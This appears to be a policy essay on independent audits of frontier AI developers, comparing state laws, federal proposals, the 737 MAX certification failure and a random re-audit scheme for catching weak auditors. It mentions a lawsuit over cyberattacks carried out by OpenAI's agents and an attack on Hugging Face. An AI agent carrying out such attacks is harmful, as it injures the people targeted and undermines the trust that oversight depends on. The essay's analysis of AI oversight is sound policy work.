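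AB 1405 requires auditors to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, which would help a regulator see what an audit missed. But the auditor gives this report to the company. The state can request information when it investigates a complaint about an auditor. The annual reports that SB 813 requires must cover an organisation's methods and funding but need not include its findings. Newsom has since ordered agencies to implement both laws faster.

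### Proposals with more public control

Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license auditors to check companies' compliance with the Act's transparency requirements, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That sounds similar to the Illinois audit. The main advantage of having CAISI license the auditors is that it tests frontier models itself, so it has people who could recognise a bad audit.

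*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, Newsom's expert report published in November, proposes that the state rather than companies set baseline standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, subject to court review. Much of that evidence would presumably come from the auditors.

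CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would consider assigning auditors to companies. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. METR acknowledged a similar worry in its report on Hugging Face. State assignment would reduce this pressure, because an auditor's next job would no longer depend on the goodwill of the last company it audited. But officials would then have to decide which auditors were qualified to audit each company.

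The report is not binding, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Kornbluh writes that a bill in Congress from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to embed outside evaluators. These evaluators could follow models that the public never sees and that an annual auditor might not hear about until months later. But under a pledge, the company can choose the evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement.

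| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the access | Who gets the full findings | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The law, with the developer's security rules | The developer | The developer, if it broke the law |
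| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from auditors CAISI has licensed | – | – | – | Nobody has to follow the auditor's advice |
| Newsom's expert report | The developer, or possibly the state | The developer | The law | The state | The developer, with state shutdown power in an emergency |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | – | The developer | – | Nobody |

### What outside checks have found so far

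No frontier developer had gone through an audit under SB 315 by the end of 2026, because the requirement starts in 2028. The nearest equivalents, such as METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic and Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra, were voluntary.

METR published unflattering findings about both companies, but OpenAI limited what METR could investigate, and Anthropic limited what METR could publish. None of this work was a full audit like those Illinois will require, which must determine whether a company has complied with its framework.

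### How many organisations could do the work

By a rough estimate, ten to twenty organisations outside government have tested a frontier model with more access than the public gets, or could soon do so. Most specialise in one kind of risk, such as hacking, biology or loss of control. METR and very few others have studied how a developer works from the inside. Large accounting firms know how to check internal controls and manage conflicts of interest, but they would have to hire or borrow people who can test models.

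That may be enough for annual audits. If ten developers qualify under the Illinois law and each audit takes as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, the work comes to 110 team-weeks a year, which would keep about two teams busy without a break. Three teams could do it with time to spare.

Continuous oversight of the kind Newsom's experts propose would need many more people. Overseeing ten developers would take at least ten permanent teams, each covering several kinds of risk. Independence rules would also shrink the pool of candidates, as they do for the EU's AI Office.

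Many companies that can legally call themselves auditors may lack the necessary skill. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, who opposed AB 1405, told legislators that there were no objective standards for judging auditors and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. A supporter of the bill compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which investors depend on. Both had a point, because financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules and AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent.

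### The offices that would enforce the rules

In California, the attorney general seeks civil penalties under *SB 53*, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the Government Operations Agency will oversee auditors. In New York, the attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers. In Illinois, companies report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, but summaries of the law disagree on who enforces it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* names both offices, while Carahsoft names only the attorney general.

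Some of these offices have relevant experience. California's emergency office runs a cybersecurity centre, New York's financial regulator examines how banks protect their systems, and the Illinois agency monitors the state's nuclear plants. Staff don't learn from this work how to draw out a frontier model's abilities. The Illinois bill gives its agency tasks such as running reporting channels, reviewing incident reports and publishing an annual summary, which a small office could do without testing a model.

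A state programme can be expensive to run even if it tests no models. The Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is between half and all of CAISI's annual appropriation. The final law might cost less, and the state can recover its costs through registration fees. But if 20 auditors registered and split the original estimate equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which could drive out small nonprofits. SB 813 passed without an appropriation.

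The penalties are small too. Carahsoft gives the Illinois maximum as $1 million, rising to $3 million. That is 0.2% to 0.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. The EU's maximum is 3%. Wilson Sonsini reports that the New York law expressly bars private lawsuits, as the Illinois law does, so harmed customers can't sue under either law if the state decides not to act.

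A state can still bring a case without evaluating a model. The week Newsom released his experts' report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. OpenAI has admitted to some attacks, so Bonta's lawyers may be able to rely largely on documents and witnesses. They would find it harder to prove that a model was too dangerous before anything had gone wrong.

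### What happened with the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades relied on manufacturers' own employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf. Until 2009, the FAA approved each Boeing engineer who did this work. After that, Boeing picked them itself, and it also paid and managed them. By the time the 737 MAX was ready, a few dozen FAA staff were overseeing a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

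The FAA delegated most of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

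The FAA had experienced engineers, detailed design rules and the legal power to take back any approval it had delegated. But it knew too little about this system to realise it should use that power. A state office that reads only an auditor's redacted report could easily make the same mistake, for example by treating a major change to a model as routine.

Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

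In 2020 Congress required the FAA to resume approving the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and to review certain new and critical design features itself before delegating any work on them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. Congress also authorised money to hire more specialists, because the FAA still needed its own experts even though it delegated work.

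AI auditors would be more independent than Boeing's engineers were, since they work for a separate organisation. Boeing was more like a developer testing its own model for a system card. But the states have fewer resources of their own than the FAA did, with no body of technical standards and few, if any, people who can test a frontier model. The 2020 reforms suggest two useful changes. A state could approve the lead auditor before the work starts, whereas Illinois only requires the finished report to list the personnel. It could also reserve new kinds of risk for public testers such as CAISI and leave familiar ones to private auditors.

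### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes drawing on expertise at research centres that the US government funds and that universities and nonprofits run. The Defense Department would designate some of them to assess frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The proposal names centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, along with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities.

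The centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on fees from AI developers. They can also generally pay staff more than the civil service does. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares the proposal to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. However, cloud companies normally hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, a conflict of interest that the proposal would avoid.

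This addresses the problem of payment better than any state law has so far. It could also start fairly quickly, because the government would not have to build a new organisation. The centres would still need to learn how to get the best performance out of the newest models, and experience with ordinary cyber defence only partly prepares them for that. Adding an assessor would also take up some of the 30 days the order allows for testing.

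The centres would be independent of developers but not of the department that would designate and fund them. That department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so Anthropic might reasonably doubt that the centres would assess its models fairly. The proposal also concerns a classified test of hacking ability, so the public would probably see little of the results. States would need the department's agreement to use the centres, whose usual work is very different from checking a company's compliance with Illinois law.

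### Can a state judge an auditor it can't replace?

The best argument for private audits is that the expertise already exists outside government and states could use it almost immediately. METR had people inside OpenAI within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, without waiting for a budget or a hiring round. An auditing firm can also offer salaries that no civil service could match and pass the cost on to developers, for whom even a $5 million audit would be cheap. One good auditor can serve several states, which makes more sense than each state building its own version of AISI.

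One objection to relying on outside auditors is that a state unable to test a model can't tell a good audit from a bad one. A weak auditor's report may look better than a careful one, because the weak auditor will report fewer problems and admit fewer gaps. If developers choose their auditors, the weak one may also get more business. California's agency can suspend a verification organisation for incompetence, but someone has to notice it first, and the developer has little reason to complain about an auditor who missed something.

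Financial auditing had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board that inspects audit firms and re-examines a sample of their work, which requires inspectors who know how to do an audit.

A similar check on AI auditors would need far fewer people than testing every model. Suppose a public team repeats each audit with a probability of one in five, chosen at random, and always recognises poor work when it looks. An auditor who does poor work every time would face the following chance of being caught after n audits:

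$$P = 1 - 0.8^n$$

The public team's chance of catching an auditor who does poor work is 67% after five audits and 89% after ten. If the team recognised poor work only half the time, the chance after five audits would fall to 41%. The team could raise these chances by planting a known fault in a test model and seeing which auditors find it.

With ten developers, the team would repeat about two audits a year. At 11 weeks each, these would take 22 weeks, leaving time to test new kinds of risk and respond to incidents. California, New York and Illinois could share one such team. At AISI's mid-range cost of about $171,000 per person, a team of ten would cost $1.7 million a year, about a third of the lowest estimate for running California's registry.
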